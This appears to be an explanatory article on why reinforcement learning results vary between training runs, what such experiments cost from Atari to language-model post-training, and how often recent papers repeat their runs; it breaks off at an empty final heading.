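# The rising cost of reinforcement learning experiments and the single-run benchmark

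## What is a training run, and why repeat it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The environment can be a game, a physics simulator, or a task whose answer a program can check. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and the agent learns by adjusting the network's weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

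A training run is one complete execution of the learning process, from initialisation to the trained agent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments, starts with the example of a maze. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it, and each step of delay shrinks that reward by 1%, so an agent that needs 17 steps scores about 0.84. The paper plots the agent's score against its experience in one run, a graph known as a learning curve. In that run, the agent found the goal early by chance, then took so long on its next attempt that its score stayed near zero for a while. By the end, it reliably reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps.

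### How a paper argues that an algorithm is better

A benchmark suite is a fixed set of environments on which researchers compare algorithms. Two older suites recur throughout the literature. One is the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games, and the other is a set of tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where jointed bodies learn to run, hop or swim. Researchers use suites because the ranking of algorithms changes from one task to the next. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) compared four well-known algorithms on MuJoCo tasks, with five training runs for each algorithm on each task. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the algorithm DDPG averaged 5,037 points and TRPO about 1,255. On Hopper, a one-legged body, DDPG averaged 1,632 and TRPO 2,965.

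To argue for a new algorithm, researchers usually train it and several older algorithms on every environment in the suite, with the same amount of experience for each. They repeat each combination of algorithm and environment a few times, average the final scores, and show a table and learning curves in which the new algorithm scores higher. Often they add an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component to see what it contributes. Some papers summarize results on the whole suite with an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores across runs and tasks.

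Researchers draw conclusions about an algorithm from a handful of agents trained with it. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to one laboratory rat, and an algorithm with fixed settings to the rat's subspecies. A rat that learns a maze quickly may be unusually quick for its subspecies, so watching one rat isn't enough to describe the subspecies. Agents trained with the same algorithm and settings also vary, because they start out differently and have different experiences during training.

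### Where the randomness comes from

Training usually begins with random weights. The agent takes some random actions to explore as it learns. The environment may also be random, as when a game sometimes ignores the player's button press. Many algorithms store past experience and learn from random batches of it, so the order of the data varies. The graphics processor (GPU) that does the calculations may add numbers in a different order each time.

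Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone measured these sources one at a time in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They used deep Q-learning, an algorithm that learns Atari games from the screen image, and controlled every source of chance so that separate runs produced identical weights. Then, for each source, they let only that source vary, trained five agents on the game Breakout for 20 million steps each, and tested each agent on 100 episodes, or plays of the game.

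| What differed between the five runs | Average final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 17% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 44% |
| Batches of stored experience | 132.8 | 7% |
| Environment (a randomised version of the game) | 29.0 | 38% |

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the order of the rows is not very reliable. The figure for batches, for instance, rises from 7% to 21% if we use each run's best score during training instead of its last. But any one source of variation was enough to make the runs diverge. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to a cascading effect. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data, so a small early difference changes an action, which changes what the agent sees and then what it learns next. The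 GPU case is the clearest example because those five agents had the same initial weights and the same programmed "random" choices, and would have stayed identical if the arithmetic were infinitely precise.

### Why fixing the seed does not remove it

Computers generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, so researchers use a different seed for each run, and "five seeds" in a paper usually means five independent training runs. In practice, a training program contains several random number generators. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a routine that separately seeds Python, its numerical library and the neural network software. It also includes a switch for deterministic arithmetic, with a comment that this can slow training and may not cover every operation.

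Fixing the seed doesn't make arithmetic repeatable, which takes a separate setting, because computers round and the order of operations can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A GPU splits long sums among many cores, and some operations add the partial results in whatever order the cores finish. For language models generating text, Thinking Machines found a different main cause. A server processes requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes.

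The consequences can be large. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained agents to manage a portfolio of Taiwanese shares, using 100 different seeds. They also trained one seed five times on the same device. Those five runs ended with excess returns between −83% and +307%, a range of 390 percentage points, or 70% of the range across all 100 seeds. Lin and colleagues checked that the initial weights were identical bit for bit, and they attribute the differences to the order of GPU arithmetic. Investment returns are an unusually volatile score, and rounding errors would produce gaps this large on few other benchmarks. In the same study, pairs of agents that shared almost all their holdings differed by as much as 311 percentage points.

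Exact repetition is possible with enough care. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a deterministic version of a robot simulator, reports that the learning curves of five runs with the same seed coincided, while those of five runs with different seeds spread widely. For language models, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes settings under which two training runs gave identical curves, though text generation was about 34% slower on average. Such guarantees hold only for one setup. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran a deterministic program on two machines with different GPUs and software versions, they got two different learning curves.

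Determinism is useful for finding bugs, but it does not make a single result representative. The fully controlled runs on Breakout all scored 146.7, while the other groups on the same version of the game averaged between 109 and 133. Repeating the controlled run would produce 146.7 again, without showing that this score is on the high side for the algorithm.

### Training again and testing again

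A researcher can repeat a reinforcement learning experiment in two ways, which papers do not always distinguish. The first is to train again from the beginning, which produces a new agent. The second is to give an already trained agent more attempts at the test task, each of which is called an evaluation sample. More evaluation samples give a more precise estimate of that agent's performance, but no information about how well the next agent would perform.

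Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trained agent succeeds in 70% of 1,000 test attempts. The 70% is a point estimate, a single number with no range of uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval, a range constructed to contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, runs here from about 67% to 73%. The researcher then trains four more agents with the same algorithm and tests them equally thoroughly. Their success rates are 52%, 61%, 74% and 58%. The average of the five is 63%, which lies outside the interval. The interval was valid for the first agent, but the researcher wanted to make a claim about the algorithm.

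The spread of scores between training runs is the run-to-run standard deviation, written σ. In the example σ is about 9 points. If a researcher makes n training runs and tests each agent m times, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the algorithm's true average) is

√(σ²/n + τ²/(nm)),

where τ is the spread between single attempts by one agent, here about 48 points because each attempt scores either 0 or 100. One run with 100 attempts has a standard error of about 10 points. Raising the number of attempts to 100,000 lowers it only to about 9, since the term σ²/n does not contain m. Five runs with 100 attempts each, 500 attempts in all, bring it down to 4.5.

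The same σ sets the noise floor, the smallest difference between two recipes that is larger than the variation between repeated runs of one recipe. The number of runs a comparison needs depends on σ and the size of the difference it is meant to detect.

An average over many runs can also hide differences between agents. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with the same algorithm on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Most agents finished with a score near −450 and a smaller group near −250, so the mean of about −425 described neither group well. Further testing of any one agent would not have revealed the other group.

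### Ten runs of one algorithm

In the best-known demonstration of the problem, presented at the AAAI conference in 2018, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, with identical settings and a different seed each time. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves seemed to come from different algorithms, one clearly better than the other. A t-test, the standard check for a difference between two averages, gave p = 0.0016, meaning that a difference at least this large would have a 0.16% probability if there were no real difference. Five runs per algorithm was common at the time, and some papers used fewer.

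The picture is better evidence than the p-value, because Henderson and colleagues ran the test across the whole course of training, where neighbouring points come from the same runs and are far from independent. Ten runs can also be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a single division shows that a false difference can arise but not how often.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, ran a cleaner version. They compared two groups of five runs on HalfCheetah, presented as two algorithms but both produced by the same implementation of DDPG. They scored each run by its average over the last 100 test episodes and treated that score as one observation, which gave five data points per group rather than 500. The test still found a significant difference (p = 0.031). When they repeatedly drew pairs of groups from a pool of 42 runs of one algorithm, false positives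 occurred somewhat more often than the test's nominal 5% rate.

### What counts as a run for a language model

Since 2024, the agent in much reinforcement learning has been a language model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The environment is the question and the checking program, and a rollout is one generated answer (in a game it would be one sequence of actions). The model generates several answers to a question, the checker typically gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and an update to the weights makes the rewarded answers more likely. A common algorithm for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of PPO. PPO trains a second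 network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares each answer with the others to the same question, by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, the comparison gives no signal. For one 32-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 32 questions per training step and 16 answers to each, which makes 512 rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) each. A training run is the whole series of such steps, from the starting model to the final one.

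Every run normally starts from the same model, so random initial weights don't cause differences between runs. *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on models that operate graphical interfaces, reports that the seed in three GRPO runs still controlled which 8,000 training prompts the run used, the order of those prompts, and the random choices in generating answers.

The same distinction between repeating the training and repeating the testing applies here. In *MLToolBench* (2026), the researchers trained each of two methods three times and tested all the final models with the same evaluation seeds, so the spread they report comes from training. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows that a single training run can mislead even when the testing is extensive. It compares GRPO with a modified version, Cue-GRPO, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with 256 attempts at each problem. In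 the main experiment, Cue-GRPO led by 8.6% to 7.6% in the share of problems solved at the first attempt. With two other training seeds, GRPO led by 8.4% to 8.3% and by 8.7% to 8.2%. Cue-GRPO was ahead in all three runs in the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

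## What makes reinforcement learning experiments expensive, and why is the cost rising?

The computing cost of a benchmark study is roughly the product of six numbers:

algorithms × tasks × hyperparameter settings × runs × steps per run × cost per step.

These factors multiply, so a study can become very large even when each one looks modest. Suppose a team compares four algorithms on ten tasks, tries five settings per algorithm, and trains every combination five times, for a total of 1,000 training runs. If each run takes ten GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), the study takes 10,000 GPU-hours. Training each combination ten times instead of five adds another 10,000.

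### The six factors

The algorithms in an experiment are the new method and the older ones it is compared with. Researchers could save money by copying the older methods' scores from earlier papers, but papers score agents in different ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compared two scoring rules on a set of Atari games, one that takes the agent's score at the end of training and one that takes a maximum over several scores. Switching rules changed the results by more than the actual difference between the algorithms, so a careful team retrains the older algorithms.

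The benchmark suite sets the number of tasks, and a team that leaves some out can't compare its average with anyone else's. Hyperparameters are values researchers choose before training, such as the size of each update to the network's weights. An algorithm may do badly only because its hyperparameters suit a different task, so researchers try several settings. Ablations also add computing. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), each one took about as much as another full training run.

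The number of steps per run determines how much experience the agent gets. Standard Atari training uses 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of play at the console's 60 frames a second. The computation per step includes simulating the environment, running the network to choose an action, and updating the weights. Small textbook environments require very little computation per step. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of fourteen such environments, for a total of some 37 million training runs.

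The number of runs is the easiest factor to cut because the cut is hard to notice in the results table. Dropping a task leaves a gap, and if a well-known algorithm is missing, a reviewer will probably ask for it. Shorter training lowers the scores and makes them hard to compare with earlier ones. But with one run instead of five, the table still has a number in every cell. The saving is also large and predictable. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe robot control, points out that each additional run with a new random seed costs the same as the first. Dropping four runs out of five therefore removes 80% of the training cost.

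Repeating runs also leaves less money for testing other hyperparameter settings. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for programming, trained models at six values of one threshold, with a single run at each. For a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in its network), the six reasoning runs took about 67,600 GPU-hours. Three runs at each value would have taken about 203,000. The same 67,600 hours would have been enough for three runs at two values, which would have given some idea of the noise but almost no idea of how the threshold affects the results. Many researchers would choose the six values, which isn't obviously wrong if the aim is to explore.

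### Atari, worked through

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that running one algorithm five times on each of more than 50 Atari games, with standard training, takes over 1,000 GPU-days. That is roughly 250 runs of about four GPU-days each. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median rental price of $1.06 an hour for older GPUs in November 2026. At that rate, 1,000 GPU-days would cost roughly $25,000.

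| Runs per game | Training runs | GPU-days | Rent at $1.06 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 200 | $5,000 |
| 5 | 250 | 1,000 | $25,000 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 10,000 | $254,000 |

Fifty runs would take 27 years on a single GPU, or a hundred days on a hundred GPUs. Comparing four algorithms would cost four times as much, about a million dollars, not including hyperparameter tuning.

Fifty runs can be a reasonable number to ask for. Jordan and colleagues estimate that highly cited papers with one, three or five runs per task would have needed at least 20 to 50 times more computing to get reliable confidence intervals. Their estimate comes from small environments and one way of combining scores, so the multiple could be quite different for Atari.

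Another way to make experiments less expensive is to shorten each run. The Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent only 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, or two to three hours of play per game. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore train five algorithms 100 times on every game, for a total of 13,000 runs. But the benchmark measures how well an agent learns from little experience, and the algorithm that does best on it may not do best after 39 days of play. Faster simulators instead reduce the computing time per step. *JAXtari* (2026), which runs Atari-style games on the GPU, needed 180 GPU-hours for its main learning curves.

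### From Atari to language models

Single runs required more computing as researchers moved on to harder games. DeepMind's AlphaStar project trained each agent for the strategy game StarCraft II for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips, or about 1,400 chip-days, compared with four GPU-days for an Atari game. OpenAI trained its system for the team game Dota 2 over ten months. OpenAI's 2022 reinforcement learning runs for Minecraft took about six days on 80 GPUs and more than 50,000 ordinary processors, which were used mostly to run the game. The Minecraft runs were shorter than the StarCraft ones partly because the agent had already learned from videos of people playing. That earlier training also required computing, but researchers can reuse a pretrained model for many runs.

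Language models follow the same pattern on a larger scale. They are first pre-trained, once, to predict text, and reinforcement learning comes later, as part of post-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pre-training, and the reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure and puts it at 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. That single run still took about 4,200 GPU-days, four times as many as the whole five-run Atari study, on much faster chips.

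Khatri and colleagues also cite a more than tenfold rise in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. Both figures are ratios from the companies' own announcements, so we can't work out from them what any of the runs cost.

Most published experiments use much smaller models. We convert GPU-hours to dollars at $1.50 to $3.00 per hour, a range taken from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The largest open example is the 32-billion-parameter "Think" version of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) breaks down its costs by stage.

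| Training | Source | GPU-hours for one run | Cost of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion parameters, image questions or software tasks | *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* | 240–288 | $1,800–4,300 |
| 7 billion parameters, reasoning | *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 608 | $4,600–9,100 |
| 32 billion parameters, reasoning | *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 11,264 | $84,000–169,000 |
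| Olmo 3 32B Think, own post-training | Morrison and colleagues | 96,561 | $0.7–1.4 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Khatri and colleagues | 100,000 | $0.75–1.5 million |

The chips differ between rows, and the Olmo figure includes a short stage of training on preferred and rejected answers before the reinforcement learning, but the range of costs is wide enough that these differences don't matter much. A university group could pay for five runs of the experiment in the top row. For the one in the bottom row, the four extra runs would cost more than half a million dollars and would probably produce models about as good as the first.

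### Why rollouts take most of the time

Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the cost of training a language model with reinforcement learning into generating rollouts, updating the weights, and scoring the answers. Under a fixed budget, spending more on one leaves less for the others. A larger model also costs more per token, so the same budget covers fewer rollouts or updates.

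Generating rollouts usually takes the largest share of training time. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) timed a model with 1.5 billion parameters on batches of 128, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Generating the answers took 320 seconds per step on average, and learning from them took 36 seconds. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) found that generation took at least half of the training time for another model of that size at every batch size they tried. Above a certain batch size, generation time grew in proportion to the number of rollouts.

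Generating text uses a GPU's arithmetic units less efficiently than updating the model does. During an update, the GPU can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which keeps those units busy. During generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to produce them one at a time. For each token, the GPU rereads the model's weights from memory and does fairly little arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits how fast it can generate text. Pre-training avoids this because the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own recent answers, so it must keep generating new text as it changes.

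Answers also vary in length, and the slowest one can hold up the rest. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a run in which answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the clock time. Generation took 81% of the time per step for the smaller of the paper's two models and 87% for the larger. In an earlier and much cheaper stage, the larger model spent more time on updates than on generation, so generation isn't always the bottleneck.

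A team can reduce the waiting by running generation and updates simultaneously on separate GPUs. The Olmo 3 team did this and found that generation was still the bottleneck. Morrison and colleagues report that the GPUs running updates sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts. Those rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens each, and producing them took 87% of the energy in the Think model's own post-training. The version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning needed about one-seventeenth as much energy for its post-training.

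Reinforcement learning yields little feedback for the amount of text the model generates. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes this argument in terms of information. In pre-training, the model has something to learn from at every token. When a program marks a finished answer right or wrong, the model gets at most one bit, whether the answer had 100 tokens or 10,000. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because one bit about whether a long solution works may be worth more than a bit about the next word on a web page. But it does explain why longer tasks are expensive to learn from, since a longer rollout costs more and still yields at most one bit.

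### Tools, containers and judges

A growing share of training uses tasks in which the model acts as an agent, reading files, running commands, looking at the results and trying again. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its own models this way. According to its *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026), rollouts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens and include hundreds of tool calls. A single rollout of that length may contain more text than a whole group of answers to a mathematics problem.

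The environment costs more too. A program checks the answer to a mathematics problem by comparing two expressions. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, scoring took 0.003 hours (about 11 seconds) over 150 training steps. A programming task needs a working copy of the software project, usually inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and installed programs. Every rollout needs a fresh container because the agent changes the files as it works. The training system has to start the container, run the agent's commands, run the project's tests and delete the container. Some of this work runs on ordinary processors, so a count of GPU-hours leaves it out. The GPU may also be idle while the tests run.

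When no program can check an answer, a second language model can judge it. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models for national use, set aside 32 extra GPUs for this throughout each reinforcement learning stage. It also estimates that the training GPUs reached about 35% of their theoretical speed in the first of these stages, compared with 85% in continued pre-training. The 35% is an average of measurements from a smaller model, with a spread of 16.5 points, but even the upper end is well below 85%. So an hour of reinforcement learning costs as much as an hour of pre-training but completes less computation.

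Agent tasks don't always make a run more expensive. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, a run of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 4,100 GPU-hours on programming tasks with tools, compared with 11,300 on pure reasoning. The tool runs had half as many steps, and each step was somewhat quicker. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, software tasks cost about the same as questions about images. Researchers may choose shorter runs and lower rollout limits when the environment is slow.

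### The cost of testing

The six-factor formula leaves out testing, which took little compute for most games but varies a lot for language models. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model took 960 GPU-hours, and testing it on two programming benchmarks, with many answers to every question, took 16 GPU-hours for one and 32 for the other. At the other extreme, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports 20 hours to three days of training for a small model and up to three days of testing per dataset, both on the same share of one GPU.

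The company Artificial Analysis has measured what agents cost per task on a set of programming benchmarks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives some of the results. An agent with Cursor's Composer 2.5 averaged $0.44 and 6.7 minutes per task, while Anthropic's Claude Code, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged $4.14 and 17.7 minutes. At those prices, five attempts at each of 500 tasks would cost between $1,100 and about $10,000, and a researcher who trains five agents would have to pay that for each one.

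Testing can therefore cost more than training when the model is small and the tasks are long. For larger models, training usually costs more, which probably influences how researchers spend their money. With the 7-billion-parameter model above, the money for one more training run would pay for at least 30 more rounds of testing on either benchmark, though every round would test the same trained model.

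### How much of the budget goes to reinforcement learning?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a figure for reinforcement learning's share of their training compute in 2026. Outside evidence suggests a rapid rise. In June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that laboratories generally spent little on reinforcement learning, especially compared with pre-training. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), also writing for SemiAnalysis, described the laboratories as intensely focused on increasing that spending.

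The marketing firm Digital Applied, summarising a post by Cursor, reports that post-training Cursor's model Composer 1.5 used more compute than pre-training its base model. Cursor started from an existing model and specialises in programming, where programs can check the answers, so its ratio may not be a good guide to that of a company that trains general models from scratch.

The best measured figure comes from Olmo 3, for which Morrison and colleagues count about 1.4 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. That is 17% of the project's compute, excluding what was used to generate training data in advance. Two smaller projects show how much the share depends on the developers' goals. *CantoneseLLM v2* used 1,697 GPU-hours for its main reinforcement learning stage and 327 for its continued pre-training and other fine-tuning combined. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026)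 lists 763 GPU-hours for its final reinforcement learning run, out of roughly 53,000 for the released model.

Reinforcement learning's share of compute may rise with the budget. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess games and then on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, to find the best way to split a fixed amount of compute between the two stages. For the smallest model in this comparison, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Reinforcement learning becomes a better use of compute than further pre-training once the model is strong enough. It is unknown whether the percentages hold for large models. Shen and colleagues chose chess because the same experiment would be prohibitively expensive at the scale of leading laboratories.

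At least 91% of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning compute went to development rather than final runs. Across the whole project, development included hyperparameter searches, failed runs, tests of data mixtures, and ablations. Morrison and colleagues don't list repeats of the final recipe. Denain and Wu find a similar imbalance at three companies, where final training runs of all kinds made up between 10% and 23% of research spending on compute. A laboratory that spends ten times as much on experiments as on its final run could afford to repeat that run, but it would have to give up several experiments with new ideas. A company trying to build the best model has little reason to do that.

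### Have prices fallen fast enough?

Computation is getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar of purchase price rose by about 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the price of a given amount of computation falls by 90% in a little under six years. By contrast, compute reportedly rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were released less than a year apart.

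The gap looks even larger over a longer period. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about a thousand times as many GPU-hours as one run on an Atari game. Roughly four years separate the Atari estimate from DeepSeek's model, and four years of improvement at 49% a year would make computation about five times cheaper. Comparing a company's flagship model with an academic benchmark is unfair, and Epoch AI's trend doesn't go back to 2021, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

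Renters have not seen all of the improvement. In Sarı's index, the median price of GPUs dating from 2020 to 2023, a group that includes Nvidia's A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, while the median for the oldest fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures don't measure the price of computation directly, because the newest chips do more work per hour and the mix of chips on offer changes from month to month. But they suggest that a research group renting the same kind of GPU as two years ago would pay slightly more now for the same experiment.

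Better algorithms lower the cost. Epoch AI cautions that data on scaling reinforcement learning is thin, but thinks reinforcement learning has probably become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, researchers could now reach the same results with much less computation.

Experiments at the leading laboratories have therefore grown much faster than prices have fallen. An experiment that stays the same size does get cheaper, and five runs on a 7-billion-parameter model may cost less than a conference trip for the team. But researchers tend to use cheaper computation for larger models and longer tasks, because the open questions are there. In 2024, Jordan and colleagues warned that environments were becoming so demanding that researchers might be able to run an algorithm only once.

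## How many runs do researchers report?

Since about 2015, deep reinforcement learning researchers have usually reported five or fewer training runs per task. Recent language model papers that discuss the number of runs often base their main result on one run and include a three-run check in an appendix.

### Five runs or fewer

Agarwal and colleagues plotted the number of runs in 19 well-known papers in order of publication, from early work on learning by prediction to DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero. Five or fewer runs became common with DQN, DeepMind's deep Q-learning system for Atari games. They attribute the change to benchmarks that need more computing, starting with the Arcade Learning Environment. Because they chose famous papers as representative examples, the plot doesn't show what the average paper did.

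Their list for the Atari 100k benchmark is closer to complete. Of the 18 earlier papers they cite, six used three runs, nine used five, two used ten and one used twenty. Most researchers used five or fewer runs, although a run on this benchmark takes far less compute than standard Atari training.

Jordan and colleagues name six highly cited papers that used one, three or five seeds for each algorithm and environment, but don't say which paper used how many. The six include the papers that introduced TRPO, DDPG and PPO, algorithms that researchers have used as baselines for years. Small numbers of runs matter because much of the field's evidence consists of score comparisons. Jordan and colleagues surveyed reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, and found such comparisons in 91% of the papers with experiments.

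As Colas and colleagues point out, every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed in 2017 used five seeds or fewer, and so did the review's own experiments. Henderson and colleagues also wrote that it was "not uncommon" for researchers to run several trials and report only the top ones. If a team trains ten agents and averages the best three, its paper shows three runs and an average score that most new runs would not reach. The reported number of runs can therefore be misleading unless the paper also says how many the team started with.

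### Ten recent examples

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many RLVR papers repeat their training. The existing reviews cover other problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) covers computing budgets, calibration and contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised scores for the same models, and found discrepancies. A starting score that is too low makes the improvement from training look larger.

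Individual papers give some idea of current practice. In *Learning Beyond What You Sample*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) train pairs of small models on mathematics and let each learn from the other's correct answers, a method called GRAFT. In *AdaC-GRPO*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) teach a model to solve Sudoku puzzles from pictures, adjusting the difficulty as it improves. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe a model that writes a short text to steer another model away from misleading sources. In *DAGent*, Liu, Sun and Tan (2026) train agents to research questions that require many searches. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) covers agents for simulated shopping and household tasks, and *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) covers models that imitate how people behave.

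| Paper or model | Training runs behind the headline result | Other training runs |
|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-Mass Alignment* | One | Two seeds for some results |
| Jang and colleagues | One, the first of three | Three for GRAFT and GRPO |
| Li and colleagues | One, the first of three | Three for AdaC-GRPO and GRPO |
| *MLToolBench* | One | Three for the new method and one baseline |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | One per setting | Three for three of the six settings |
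| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | One | Two more for both methods |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | One | None in the published cost breakdown |
| Hsu and colleagues | Average of three | A fourth, with a repeated seed |
| Liu and colleagues | Average of three | One for most ablations |
| *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* | Average of three | None; the earlier supervised stage ran once |

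Seven of the ten headline results come from a single run, and nobody trained a method with more than three different seeds. The table gives examples and is not a full survey. Nearly all of these papers discuss training seeds somewhere, and papers that report a single run without comment are missing, so single runs are probably more common than the table suggests.

### One run in the main table, three in the appendix

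In six of the seven single-run cases, the researchers trained at least some of their methods again. For four of these cases, we can compare the new method's lead in the headline run with its average lead over three runs.

| Comparison | Lead in the headline run (points) | Average lead over three runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GRAFT over GRPO, average of six comparisons | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| AdaC-GRPO over GRPO, Sudoku | 15.9 | 16.4 |
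| *MLToolBench*, tasks similar to the training tasks | 21.2 | 20.8 |
| *MLToolBench*, less similar tasks | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Cue-GRPO over GRPO, first attempt at AIME problems | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The headline run was reasonably representative in every row except the last, *When Correct Solutions Repeat*. The GRAFT figure doesn't show the changes in individual comparisons. GRAFT's lead shrank in four of the six, grew in one and stayed the same in one, and its largest lead fell from 4.5 points to 4.0. The GRAFT paper's abstract gives the first-run leads of 2.1 points on average and up to 4.5.

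The Sudoku paper shows why it helps to know how researchers chose the run they feature. Li and colleagues used their first seed in the main table, and it turned out to be the best of three for both GRPO and their own method, AdaC-GRPO. This may look like selection, though a seed chosen in advance would still have had a one-in-nine chance of being the best for both. Using that seed also helped GRPO more than it helped AdaC-GRPO, so it gave their method no advantage in the comparison. They argue that the differences between seeds are far smaller than their lead over a rival method on the hardest puzzles, which is true of the two methods they ran with several seeds.

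The appendix checks usually leave out most of the competitors. Jang and colleagues repeated GRAFT and the standard version of GRPO, but not the two rival methods for sharing answers between models or the versions of GRPO with more answers per question. Li and colleagues trained each competitor only once, except for GRPO. The closest of these was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards questions on which all answers receive the same reward. It solved 54.0% of the puzzles, against 58.6% for AdaC-GRPO. This 4.6-point gap is much wider than the 0.7 points between AdaC-GRPO's best and worst runs, so it is probably real, but a single run doesn't show how much DAPO's results vary.

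Researchers may also choose among many versions of a model within a single run. Jang and colleagues tested each model every five steps and reported the version with the highest average score on the same benchmarks they used for their results. Each run had 174 steps, so they had more than 30 versions to choose from. They applied this rule to every method and cite other papers that do the same. Selecting the best version still raises the scores, and it raises them more for methods whose scores fluctuate during training. Hsu and colleagues avoided the problem by always using the model from the final step.

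### Averages of three

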